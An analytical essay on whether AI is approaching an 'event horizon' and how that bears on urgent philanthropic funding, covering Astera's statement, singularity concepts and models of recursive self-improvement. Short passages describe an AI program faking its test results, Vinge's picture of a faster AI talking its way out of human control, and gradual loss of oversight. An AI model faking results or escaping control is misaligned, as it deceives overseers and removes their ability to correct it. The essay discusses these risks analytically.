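# Whether AI is nearing a sharp transition, and what that would mean for funding hard technical problems

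## The argument for urgent funding and where it was made

On 23 February 2026 the Astera Institute, a private foundation in Emeryville, California, published *Sharpening Astera's focus*, a short statement about the research it intends to support. Astera's founders, Jed McCaleb and Seemay Chou, wrote that "as AI ushers civilization toward an event horizon", more people should be working on "the hardest problems with many shots on goal". In discussions of AI, an event horizon is a future point after which nobody can predict events, or after which nobody can reverse them. McCaleb and Chou do not say which they mean, and they give no date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the phrase about AI in 2025. Shots on goal are separate attempts at one problem, and a funder backs many of them when nobody knows which will succeed.

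Other funders reason similarly. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, launched a grant programme for AI safety research in July 2025. It explained its first 60 awards by citing the concern that methods that work for today's AI systems may not work for more capable ones. A foundation that accepts this argument will probably spend sooner, and on more projects, than one that does not.

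McCaleb and Chou, who are married, started Astera in 2020 with their own money. McCaleb is a software developer who, according to the B612 Foundation's *Jed McCaleb & Seemay Chou*, created the file-sharing network eDonkey2000, launched the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs. He also founded Vast, which is building a commercial space station. Chou is a biologist who, according to Astera's *Leadership*, earned her doctorate at Berkeley, was an assistant professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and now runs her own company, Arcadia Science. A Forbes article available on QOSHE as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026) puts McCaleb's fortune at about $3.9 billion. He told Forbes that cryptocurrency had been "a big detour" and that he had wanted to work on AI the whole time.

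### The gap between public funding and private markets

McCaleb and Chou begin the statement by complaining that important research "often falls through the cracks of public funding and private markets", a concern unrelated to any deadline. They mean work that could matter a great deal but is risky, slow or based on an unpopular idea.

The fullest explanation of why no institution would take on such work is in *Why I'm joining Astera to lead Radial*, by Becky Pferdehirt, who was a biotech investor before she took over Radial, Astera's life sciences division. She argues that university scientists have to train students and publish novel findings, so they struggle to justify a long project with no obvious paper at the end, and that competition for credit discourages real teamwork. Companies are very good at turning discoveries into products but have little reason to do basic research, build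 tools for everyone or share their data. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, want a large return within about ten years. As an investor, Pferdehirt kept seeing companies with broadly useful technology narrow their focus to the first thing they could sell. She calls the gap left by universities, companies and investors a "missing middle".

Her example is the Diffuse Project, Radial's first programme. Its scientists are redesigning X-ray crystallography, a standard way of working out a protein's shape, to keep the information about protein motion that the usual procedure discards. Radial's staff work with several universities and national laboratories, and the team releases everything openly as it goes. A company would not pay for this, since it could not keep the result to itself.

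Astera's answer is philanthropy. A grant is money that a foundation gives for a stated purpose without asking for repayment or a share in the results. In May 2026, for instance, *Radial Supports The Deliverome Project* (Pferdehirt, 2026) announced $5 million for a new nonprofit that will map the proteins on the surface of human cells, so that drug developers can aim medicines at the right ones. McCaleb and Chou also list hiring, contracts, competitions and investments in companies as tools, and Astera's *Foundation* describes grants and investments as a continuum. Urgency could be a reason to use any of these tools.

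### Five premises and a conclusion

Four terms recur below. A frontier AI laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition, but the Forbes article uses a common one, the threshold at which AI systems can perform tasks as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly everything. It was already being discussed at Astera in January, when Nielsen gave a talk there on its risks six days before McCaleb and Chou's statement came out. He published the talk in *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026). Alignment, as AISI defines the field, is the problem of building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control.

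McCaleb and Chou pack their argument into a single sentence. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI is nearing a sharp transition, that is, a change in the pace or effects of AI that compresses years of earlier progress into months.
2. Work finished after the transition will count for much less than work finished before it.
3. Markets, governments and future AI systems will not solve the hard problems in time.
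4. Money spent now can yield results before the transition.
5. Nobody knows which approach will work, so many attempts beat a few.

Therefore, funders should pay for many attempts at the hardest problems now.

The statement contains only part of this argument. The event horizon corresponds to the sharp transition, though McCaleb and Chou never call it near. Their complaint about public funding and markets covers most of the third premise, but they do not discuss whether AI systems might do the research instead. The shots on goal are the fifth premise, which they support by saying that the right experiments are not always obvious and that "success might look nothing like expected". They do not claim that late work loses its value or that research they fund today will be ready in time, so anyone who accepts the conclusion because of a deadline has to add those claims. Strictly, they ask for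 more people rather than more money, but they write as funders in a paragraph about what is "ripe for philanthropy", so it is natural to read this as a call for money.

A coming sharp transition would not by itself be a reason to hurry, because the years after it might be a good time to do research, or even a better one. The case for urgency also depends on the claim that work finished after the transition will be worth much less, which can be called the closing window. Even if there is such a deadline, it doesn't follow that a philanthropist should pay for the work. If a company or a government agency would do the same work anyway, a grant only changes who pays for it. And if AI systems become able to do the research quickly and cheaply while there is still time to use the results, a foundation might do better to keep its money until then.

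The argument also depends on lead time, the time between paying for a research project and being able to use its result. A foundation can be right about the deadline and about nobody else acting, and still waste its money on a project that finishes too late. Even if everything up to this point holds, the foundation could still be right to give its whole budget to the single best team. The case for funding many attempts now follows only if it is uncertain which approach will work. In the same statement, McCaleb and Chou announce that they are narrowing Astera to two areas, intelligence and AI-enabled life sciences, which seems at odds with funding many attempts. Presumably they want many attempts within each area, or many across all the people and funders who work on it.

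Most of the premises can be true to different degrees. Work that arrives late might lose a tenth of its value or nearly all of it, and a funder should hurry much more in the second case. Refuting the argument from urgency would remove one reason to fund the research, in particular the reason to fund it quickly, but the research could still be a good use of money. Pferdehirt's missing middle would exist even if nobody had ever built a large AI model, and a foundation could fund the Diffuse Project for that reason alone.

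### A near horizon and long timelines

Two sentences before they mention the event horizon, McCaleb and Chou praise work that "requires long timelines". In the statement's third paragraph, they cite "long timelines" again to explain why their two chosen areas need philanthropy, and later they say they want an organisation that can sustain technical work "over decades". In announcements before and after the statement, Astera also made ten-year commitments to neuroscience (Astera, 2025), brain-inspired AI (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*) and the life sciences (Chou, 2026, *Announcing Radial, Astera's new life sciences division*), for roughly $2 billion in all.

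A nearer event horizon makes the work more urgent but leaves fewer long projects that can help. If a ten-year project starts in 2026 and the transition comes in 2040, the result is ready four years early. If the transition comes in 2030, the result is six years late, and most of the money is wasted if the window for useful work has closed by then, as the argument assumes. Anyone who stresses both the nearness of the horizon and the value of slow research has to explain how they fit together, and McCaleb and Chou do not try to.

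This is a tension rather than a flat contradiction, partly because they never say how far off the horizon is. Elsewhere, Astera's language about timing varies. In a job advertisement, Built In's *Head of Bio AI*, Astera expects unprecedented scientific advances in "the coming years", while its *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines* says humans will have to change to stay relevant "over the next few decades". If the horizon is decades away, ten-year projects finish in time, but the reason to hurry is less clear.

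McCaleb's own technical views may also suggest a later date. According to the Forbes article, he and Dileep George, the former DeepMind researcher who leads Astera's AI work, bonded over their doubt that scaling up transformers (the type of neural network behind ChatGPT) will produce AGI. If they are right, progress with current methods may stall before the transition, which would then depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

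Astera could also be hedging. It says on its home page that it does not know exactly what will happen in the coming years and that it concentrates on areas that will matter in most possible futures. On this view, it would fund a ten-year project in case the transition is at least ten years away. That is a sensible way to spend money under uncertainty, but it is a weaker position than the argument from urgency, because the project would be useful mainly if the transition is late.

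Chou gives another answer, at least for biology. She calls AI a "forcing function" on the field. She expects it to expose how badly the existing system of data, methods and publishing suits the needs of AI-assisted scientists, though she does not expect it to solve hard problems immediately. Pferdehirt likewise writes that researchers produce most data with no thought of reuse, and that AI makes this old problem much worse. If that is right, a well-made public dataset is worth more once capable AI exists to learn from it. This gives a funder a reason to begin now, but it is the opposite of the closing-window argument, because the work gains value as AI advances. So a reader can agree with Chou about biology and still reject the argument from a deadline.

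Long projects can also produce useful results before they finish. In *Neuro*, Astera promises to share results, data, code and methods "as they come", so some of a ten-year programme's work might be usable in its third year, though how much depends on the problem.

### One argument, several problems

Whether the five premises hold depends heavily on what the money is for. Astera alone makes some version of this argument for at least four kinds of research, and the argument could succeed for one but not another.

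The deadline for alignment comes from the problem itself, because people who need a reliable way to control a very powerful AI system need it before they switch the system on. In *AI Safety*, Astera names Simplex as its largest effort in this area. Simplex is trying to build a rigorous theory of how artificial and biological networks organise information internally. Astera hopes that a better understanding of intelligence will show which paths to advanced AI are safer and help steer global progress toward them. For that to work, the findings have to arrive while the frontier laboratories can still change direction. This makes the claim that time is limited easier to defend for alignment than for the other problems, but it also makes it more serious if the research takes too long.

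New AI architectures are a stranger case. McCaleb argues that commercial money goes overwhelmingly into scaling transformers, which could leave the field in a local minimum, a solution better than any close to it but worse than one further away. He says present systems plan poorly over long sequences of actions, do not learn continuously from experience, and need enormous amounts of data where a person needs a handful of examples. He adds that nobody yet knows how to keep their goals aligned with human values in situations they were not trained for. The premise about many attempts matters most here, and an earlier version of Astera's *Neuro-AI* described supporting "alternate pathways and new models". But McCaleb also wants to "accelerate the development of safe, efficient and aligned AGI". A success would be part of the transition and might bring it nearer, so it makes little sense to treat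 this research simply as preparation for it.

Astera's neuroscience programme, led by Doris Tsao, has more than one aim, and the prospect of an AI transition makes some more urgent than others. Tsao's team plans to make large-scale recordings of brain activity, form a hypothesis about how the brain encodes the world, and test it by writing patterns into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted experience. Astera places this work between academic laboratories and clinical device companies, neither of which could do it alone. One aim is to find out whether AI systems can have experiences, a question Astera thinks will be impossible to ignore as they grow more capable. An answer would be most useful before people have built such systems in large numbers. Another aim is to treat disorders such as depression and Alzheimer's disease. A treatment that came after the transition would still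 help patients, unless AI systems had already found one.

The closing-window argument is even harder to defend for the life sciences. A map of the proteins on human cells would not obviously become less useful if AI became much more powerful, and by Chou's reasoning it might become more useful. A funder has to decide whether AI systems, or companies using them, would soon make the same map anyway for a fraction of the price.

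## What "event horizon" means

In physics, an event horizon is a boundary in space and time, and no signal from behind it can ever reach an outside observer. The best-known kind surrounds a black hole, an object so dense that even light cannot escape. There is no surface to hit at the boundary, but anything that crosses it can only keep falling inward. If the black hole is large enough, someone falling in "may not notice anything special at all", as the physics textbook on LibreTexts puts it. Near a small black hole, gravity pulls so much harder on the traveller's feet than on his head that it kills him on the way in. A person could survive the crossing only if the black hole had at least about 10,000 times the mass of the Sun.

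Instruments would not help the traveller either. The horizon's position depends on the black hole's whole future, including whatever falls in later, so nobody can locate it for certain with measurements made in one place over a limited time. An entire civilisation could cross a horizon without knowing. If all the stars in the Milky Way drifted slowly toward its centre, they would be inside a shared horizon long before they collided, and people living among them could carry on as usual for a while.

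Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get out, so nobody outside can see what happens inside, and nobody who enters can return. With AI, these two properties need not go together, since a change could be unforeseen but easy to reverse, or irreversible even though people foresaw it in detail. Writers on AI also use "event horizon", or the related word "singularity" (in physics, the point of infinite density at a black hole's centre), for a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, or for a steady acceleration of technology in general.

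### Where the ideas came from

The idea of a limit to prediction comes mainly from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether through AI, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy that animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A mind that could run such trials much faster still would, he argued, leave human experience as far behind as humans have left the animals. Vinge thought science fiction writers had noticed this limit first, because they kept running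 into "an opaque wall" when they tried to imagine the future carefully.

He combined this idea with the others, though, describing the Singularity as a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which is a claim about speed and power. He also made some predictions about what lay beyond the wall. He thought that human extinction was possible and that the new minds would be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought people could still influence the outcome by choosing the conditions in which it began, just as a small push can start an avalanche, although he admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right one.

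The idea of this feedback loop predates Vinge. In a passage he quotes, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, producing an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) also saw a limit to prediction, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

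The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of steady acceleration. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) claimed that the rate of technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first years. In his account, growth stays continuous and finite, and looks like a rupture only to people whose own minds have not improved. He uses the phrase "event horizon" himself, and says he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it.

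### Three schools that people run together

By 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was annoyed at how mixed up these ideas had become. Yudkowsky (2007) divided talk of the Singularity into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
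| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind. | Nobody can know what a smarter mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, and progress surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

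He named Kurzweil as an advocate of accelerating change, Vinge of the event horizon, and Good and himself of the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology is accelerating, smarter-than-human minds will probably arrive sooner than people expect. If such minds arrive, they will make the world stranger, and they will add to the acceleration because they will be good at making technology.

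The strong claims, however, conflict with one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make predictions about 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, this person is predicting what a superior mind will do, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. They are also assuming that progress will keep to its old schedule after much faster minds have taken over the work, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. The strong event horizon and intelligence explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Anyone who says that AI will surge to superintelligence and stop only near the limits of physics is making a fairly detailed prediction about a period that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

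Usage has not become much more consistent since. The online forum LessWrong mostly uses "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, as does the philosopher David Chalmers. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) calls this the core sense of the word and treats rapid change with unpredictable consequences as a loose sense. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, alignment researchers no longer use the term much.

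They talk more about takeoff, the transition to superintelligence, and whether it will be fast or slow. Feedback and speed are separate questions here too. AISafety.info gives the example of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects a slow takeoff, in which growth is continuous and becomes very fast only later. A sudden jump could also come from ordinary human research, without the feedback loop.

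### What funders could know about an unpredictable future

If the strong event horizon claim is true, the future after smarter-than-human AI is absolutely unpredictable, and nobody can say which research will be useful then. A funder could not claim that alignment research will be useful after the horizon, or that a map of human cell proteins will lose its value, because both are predictions about that future. The premise that late work will count for much less than early work is also a prediction about it, so the strong claim would undermine the argument for urgent funding along with every argument against it.

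If what happens after the event horizon is wholly unpredictable, the only research with a clear value is research that helps people before the horizon arrives. Research finished by then could still affect what happens afterward, but as far as anyone can tell, it would be as likely to do harm as good. Spreading the money over many projects does not solve this.

The strong claim is probably too strong. It rests on an analogy with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Yudkowsky gives the argument that to know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. That is true of single moves, but a beginner who watched Deep Blue play another beginner could be almost certain that Deep Blue would win. Knowing a stronger player's goal can be enough to predict the result without predicting how it comes about.

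A funder often needs predictions of this rougher kind, such as whether people will still get ill, or whether anyone will still be able to correct an AI system that does something harmful. Nobody can answer these questions with confidence, but people can make informed guesses about them, which they can't do about the design of a superintelligent machine. Astera says it concentrates on areas that will matter in most possible futures, which also makes sense only if people can say something about those futures. So when McCaleb and Chou write that AI is ushering civilization toward an event horizon, it would be uncharitable to read this as the strong claim, which would leave them no reason to prefer the problems they chose.

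### The point of no return

The other half of the physics metaphor, the point of no return, is easier to connect with a deadline. It is the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and it may come well before any visible upheaval.

A story Kurzweil tells about exponential growth illustrates this. The owner of a lake stays at home to stop lily pads, which double in number every few days, from covering the water and killing his fish. After months, the pads cover less than 1 percent of the lake, so he goes on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, and when he comes home a few weeks later they have covered the lake and the fish are dead. If he could not have returned early and nobody else was looking after the lake, the point of no return for the fish was the moment he left, when more than 99 percent of the water was still clear. The growth was smooth throughout,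 and anyone who knew the doubling time could have predicted it.

The same worry about AI is older than the word "singularity". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the subject, quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines began to think they would soon outstrip people, and that "at some stage" people should expect them "to take control". Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil and Chalmers both quote Good's sentence without that condition, which keeps the feedback loop but omits the question of who controls it.

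Many changes are irreversible without being points of no return in this sense. The world could not now give up farming, because most people alive would starve, but people kept making decisions about farming and everything else after it spread. Kurzweil says that the Singularity will transform human life irreversibly, yet he expects people to merge with their technology and gain more power over their own fates, so on his view they would still have a great deal to decide.

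Chalmers gives a way to tell the two apart. He argues that human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion unless something stops it, such as a disaster, lack of interest or active prevention. As long as people can still choose active prevention and make it work, they have not passed the point of no return, however fast things are moving. The point is hard to see because it depends on what people could do if they tried, which they may not find out until they try.

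### "We are past the event horizon"

Altman (2025) opens *The Gentle Singularity* by saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He defines neither term, so readers have to infer their meaning from the rest of the essay.

He almost certainly doesn't mean a limit to prediction, because he makes several predictions himself. He forecasts AI systems that can figure out novel insights in 2026 and robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027, followed by a decade in which intelligence and energy become abundant while people still love their families and swim in lakes. He admits that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035. But near the end he writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which is nearly the opposite of saying that the future can't be foreseen.

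The feedback loop fits better. Altman says that scientists report being two or three times more productive than before AI, and that researchers can use AI to do faster AI research. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but concedes that it is not the same as an AI system updating its own code without help. He adds that the money AI makes pays for more data centres, and that robots may soon build other robots. He does not claim that researchers can do a decade's work in a year or a month, only that the rate of progress would obviously be quite different if they could.

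He also sounds like Kurzweil. Progress, he says, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is a fair description of exponential growth, but it weakens his opening line. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so someone in 1990 could have written the same line. If progress is one smooth exponential, its shape gives no reason to single out 2025 as the year the world crossed a threshold.

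If Altman means a point of no return, he probably means that superintelligence is coming, not that its consequences are settled. He writes that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", which suggests that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does. But he also recommends solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country. He expects society to make mistakes and learn from them. This advice would be pointless if human decisions could no longer change the outcome. A funder could agree with him completely and conclude that there is time for research to matter.

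Altman himself remarks that things are so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Life could look normal even if the world were past an event horizon. If the horizon is a point of no return, it can be crossed unnoticed, as the lake owner found out. If it is the start of a feedback loop, the early gains may be small. But life would also look normal if there were no horizon at all, so an ordinary-looking 2025 is not evidence for or against Altman's claim. Evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as measurements of how fast AI research is moving.

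About a week after Altman's essay appeared, Kahn (2025) wrote in *Past the event horizon?*, a Fortune newsletter, that many people on social media were speculating about what new development had prompted it, while others accused Altman of "shameless hype". Kahn does not name the critics, but their complaint is somewhat fair to the opening sentence. Altman runs a company that benefits when investors believe superintelligence is close, and he gives no source for the productivity gains that are his main evidence of faster research. The complaint is less fair to the rest of the essay, where he is more careful.

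Kahn took the event horizon to be the moment when AI begins to improve itself. He placed Altman in the "slowish" takeoff camp and thought Altman might be right. Kahn's evidence was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program by the AI researcher Jeff Clune and a team at the Japanese company Sakana AI. The program changes its own code, takes a programming test and stores the new version in an archive, from which it can pick versions to modify further. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common test of programming ability, had risen from 20 to 50 percent.

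This is a limited kind of self-improvement, because the program rewrote the code around a language model but not the model itself. It also sometimes faked its test results. The researchers could catch this because they had a record of every change that the program could not alter. So in 2025 there was a working feedback loop that people could still inspect and switch off.

### Three imagined cases

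Unpredictability, irreversibility and speed are easy to confuse because the most dramatic stories about AI combine all three, so it helps to imagine them separately.

Suppose first that AI doubles the speed of research, and progress then settles at the new rate because the feedback dies out. This is about the mildest change that anyone could call a sharp transition. Forecasters can keep many of their old predictions and bring the dates forward, and people can still make every decision they could make before. A method for controlling AI systems that arrives a year after the doubling is still useful, because people can still apply it.

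Suppose that governments and companies hand decisions over to AI systems a few at a time, over fifty years. Each handover is sensible enough, and nothing speeds up. By the end, people depend on the systems so heavily and understand them so poorly that they could not take the decisions back. A careful observer might have predicted all of this. The scenario has a point of no return without an intelligence explosion or a sharp transition. After that point, research that people need in order to stay in charge, such as a method for keeping AI under human control, would be nearly useless because nobody could apply it. Perhaps little other research would lose its value. A new treatment for Alzheimer's disease, for example, might be as valuable as ever.

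Finally, suppose that within a few months AI systems go from helping scientists to outdoing them in every field, and nobody can predict what the systems will do next. Suppose also that people can shut down any system, cancel any decision and repair any damage. The case is artificial, since nobody can bring back the dead or make the world forget how to build a weapon. The transition would be fast and unpredictable but reversible, so people could still use research that came late to fix what went wrong.

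The second premise of the funding argument, that work finished after the transition will count for much less, therefore needs a point of no return. The first premise, that AI is nearing a sharp transition, is about speed. Because "event horizon" can mean either a point of no return or a rapid change, people can easily mistake evidence that AI is advancing faster for evidence that the time to act is running out. Anyone who makes the argument has to show that the transition would bring a point of no return.

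Vinge gives one reason to think it would. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. If AI systems came to think that much faster than the people overseeing them, people could lose control of them because of speed alone. How likely that is depends a good deal on how much AI can speed up its own development.

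## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

AI that helps with AI research could cause a one-off jump in AI capability, after which progress continues at its old rate. Progress could also be exponential, with every doubling taking the same time, or faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, which is what people mean by an intelligence explosion. Or it could slow, with each doubling taking longer. The table shows how many months AI software needs to become a given number of times better if the first doubling takes four months. In the one-off jump, the software becomes four times better overnight in month 8.

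| Pattern | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off jump | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Exponential | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 40 |
| Faster than exponential | 4 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.2 | 15.4 | 23.2 |
| Slowing | 4 | 8.6 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 80.7 |

These patterns are hard to tell apart early on. Faster-than-exponential growth makes the software 32 times better less than five months sooner than exponential growth does, and the one-off jump gets there before either. Rapid progress or one unusually short doubling is therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A long run of shrinking doubling times would be better evidence, though companies could also produce one for a while by hiring more people and buying more chips.

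### The feedback loop step by step

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form it reads:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. R is research effort, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace.

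The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless effort increases. β seems to be well above zero in most fields. In agriculture, computer hardware and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

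While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI systems did the research, better software would also increase R. Suppose a company's AI systems find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power. The company can then run twice as many copies on the chips it already owns. The extra copies speed up the search for the next improvement, but that improvement is harder to find because the easy ones are gone. Progress accelerates if the extra research more than makes up for the added difficulty.

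A single company could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one). In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per research task, with tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even their low figure, 2 million, is far more than the few thousand researchers that the leading companies employ.

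If AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, R rises in proportion to S. Replacing R with S, and absorbing any constant into a, gives a simpler equation:

growth rate of S = a × S^(λ−β)

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β. Suppose λ−β is 0.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes four months, the sixth takes two months and the eleventh takes one. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings take only 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, in total. At that point, S becomes infinite in the model.

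If λ−β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Progress never stops, but the tenth doubling finishes nearly seven years after the start. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential. Fairly small differences in λ and β, which are hard to measure, therefore determine whether progress runs away or slows down.

The step from S to R is also less certain than the example suggests. The step is straightforward when software needs less compute to run, because the company can run more copies. When software gets smarter instead, someone has to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume research effort still rises in proportion to S, which they admit is questionable. They also point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, in which case smarter AI would add more to research effort than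 they assume.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

The model reaches infinity because it assumes that λ and β never change. Chan and colleagues argue that they would have to, because hardware can run only so fast and researchers have to solve some problems in order, however many researchers there are. Some parts of an AI system also have little room for improvement. If code already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. The equation is also less reliable at very high speeds, because economists have tested it mostly on fields that grow by a few percent a year.

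*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a trend that pointed to infinity. The Royal Navy's largest warships grew faster and faster, on a curve that implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s. Around that time, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody seems to have built a larger ship for about forty years.

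A runaway model can still describe the period before progress hits a limit. Suppose software could become at most about a thousand times better. With λ−β at 0.2, it would reach that limit in about 23 months, and progress by then would be four times as fast as at the start. Most people would call that a sharp transition, even though progress stays finite.

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, have tried to estimate what would happen in this period. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI systems able to do all AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", which would need no new chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden followed this with a model that depends on four main quantities:

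- **The initial speed-up.** If full automation at once made progress five times faster, the 31 months in the example would shrink to about six.
- **The returns to research, r.** This is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** A limit of ten times the starting level would end the process after little more than three doublings.
- **The diminishing returns to many researchers working in parallel.** These determine how much difference millions of extra copies make.

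The published estimates of r are mostly above 1. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on the recent pace of software progress, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months.

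This result is much less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. In two of the three areas, Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent ranges for r extend well below 1, so progress could slow instead. A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate, while Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same r only stretches the 17 months to about 23. A bigger concern is that the data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Some progress that looks like the result of clever research may have required bigger computers, so r could be lower when the hardware is fixed. But r could also be higher than estimated, partly because most of the estimates leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training.

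### Work that AI cannot speed up

In the example, AI does all the research, but in practice some of the work may be impossible to speed up. If such work takes up two months of a ten-month project and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 months. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take two months, so it could never go more than five times faster, however many AI researchers a company has.

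Parts of AI research are slow. The main training run of a large model can take three months or more. Some decisions may need what researchers often call taste, a kind of judgment that AI systems lack.

The usual reply is that this fifth would shrink. If better AI can take over half of the remaining work, a tenth is left and the ceiling rises to ten times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a growth model by separating two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI research for the same computing power. Greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the simple arithmetic above, efficiency moves a project closer to its ceiling but doesn't raise it, which only capability can do. For example, a company whose AI system lacks taste would still have to wait for people who have it, however many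 copies of the system it ran.

Companies can also reduce training delays by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one from scratch, and by making training more efficient so that runs are shorter. Nobody has shown how much this would help. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottlenecks, but they say nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

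Even if the objection stands, a fivefold limit on the speedup would rule out a runaway but still allow five years of progress in twelve months. That is a sharp enough transition for the funding argument. To deny that such a transition is coming, someone would have to argue that the slow share of the work is larger, perhaps half, or that AI will not do the rest quickly.

The software itself can also be a bottleneck. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the run would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such progress a growth spurt, because it looks like a self-sustaining acceleration until AI has finished improving the easier part.

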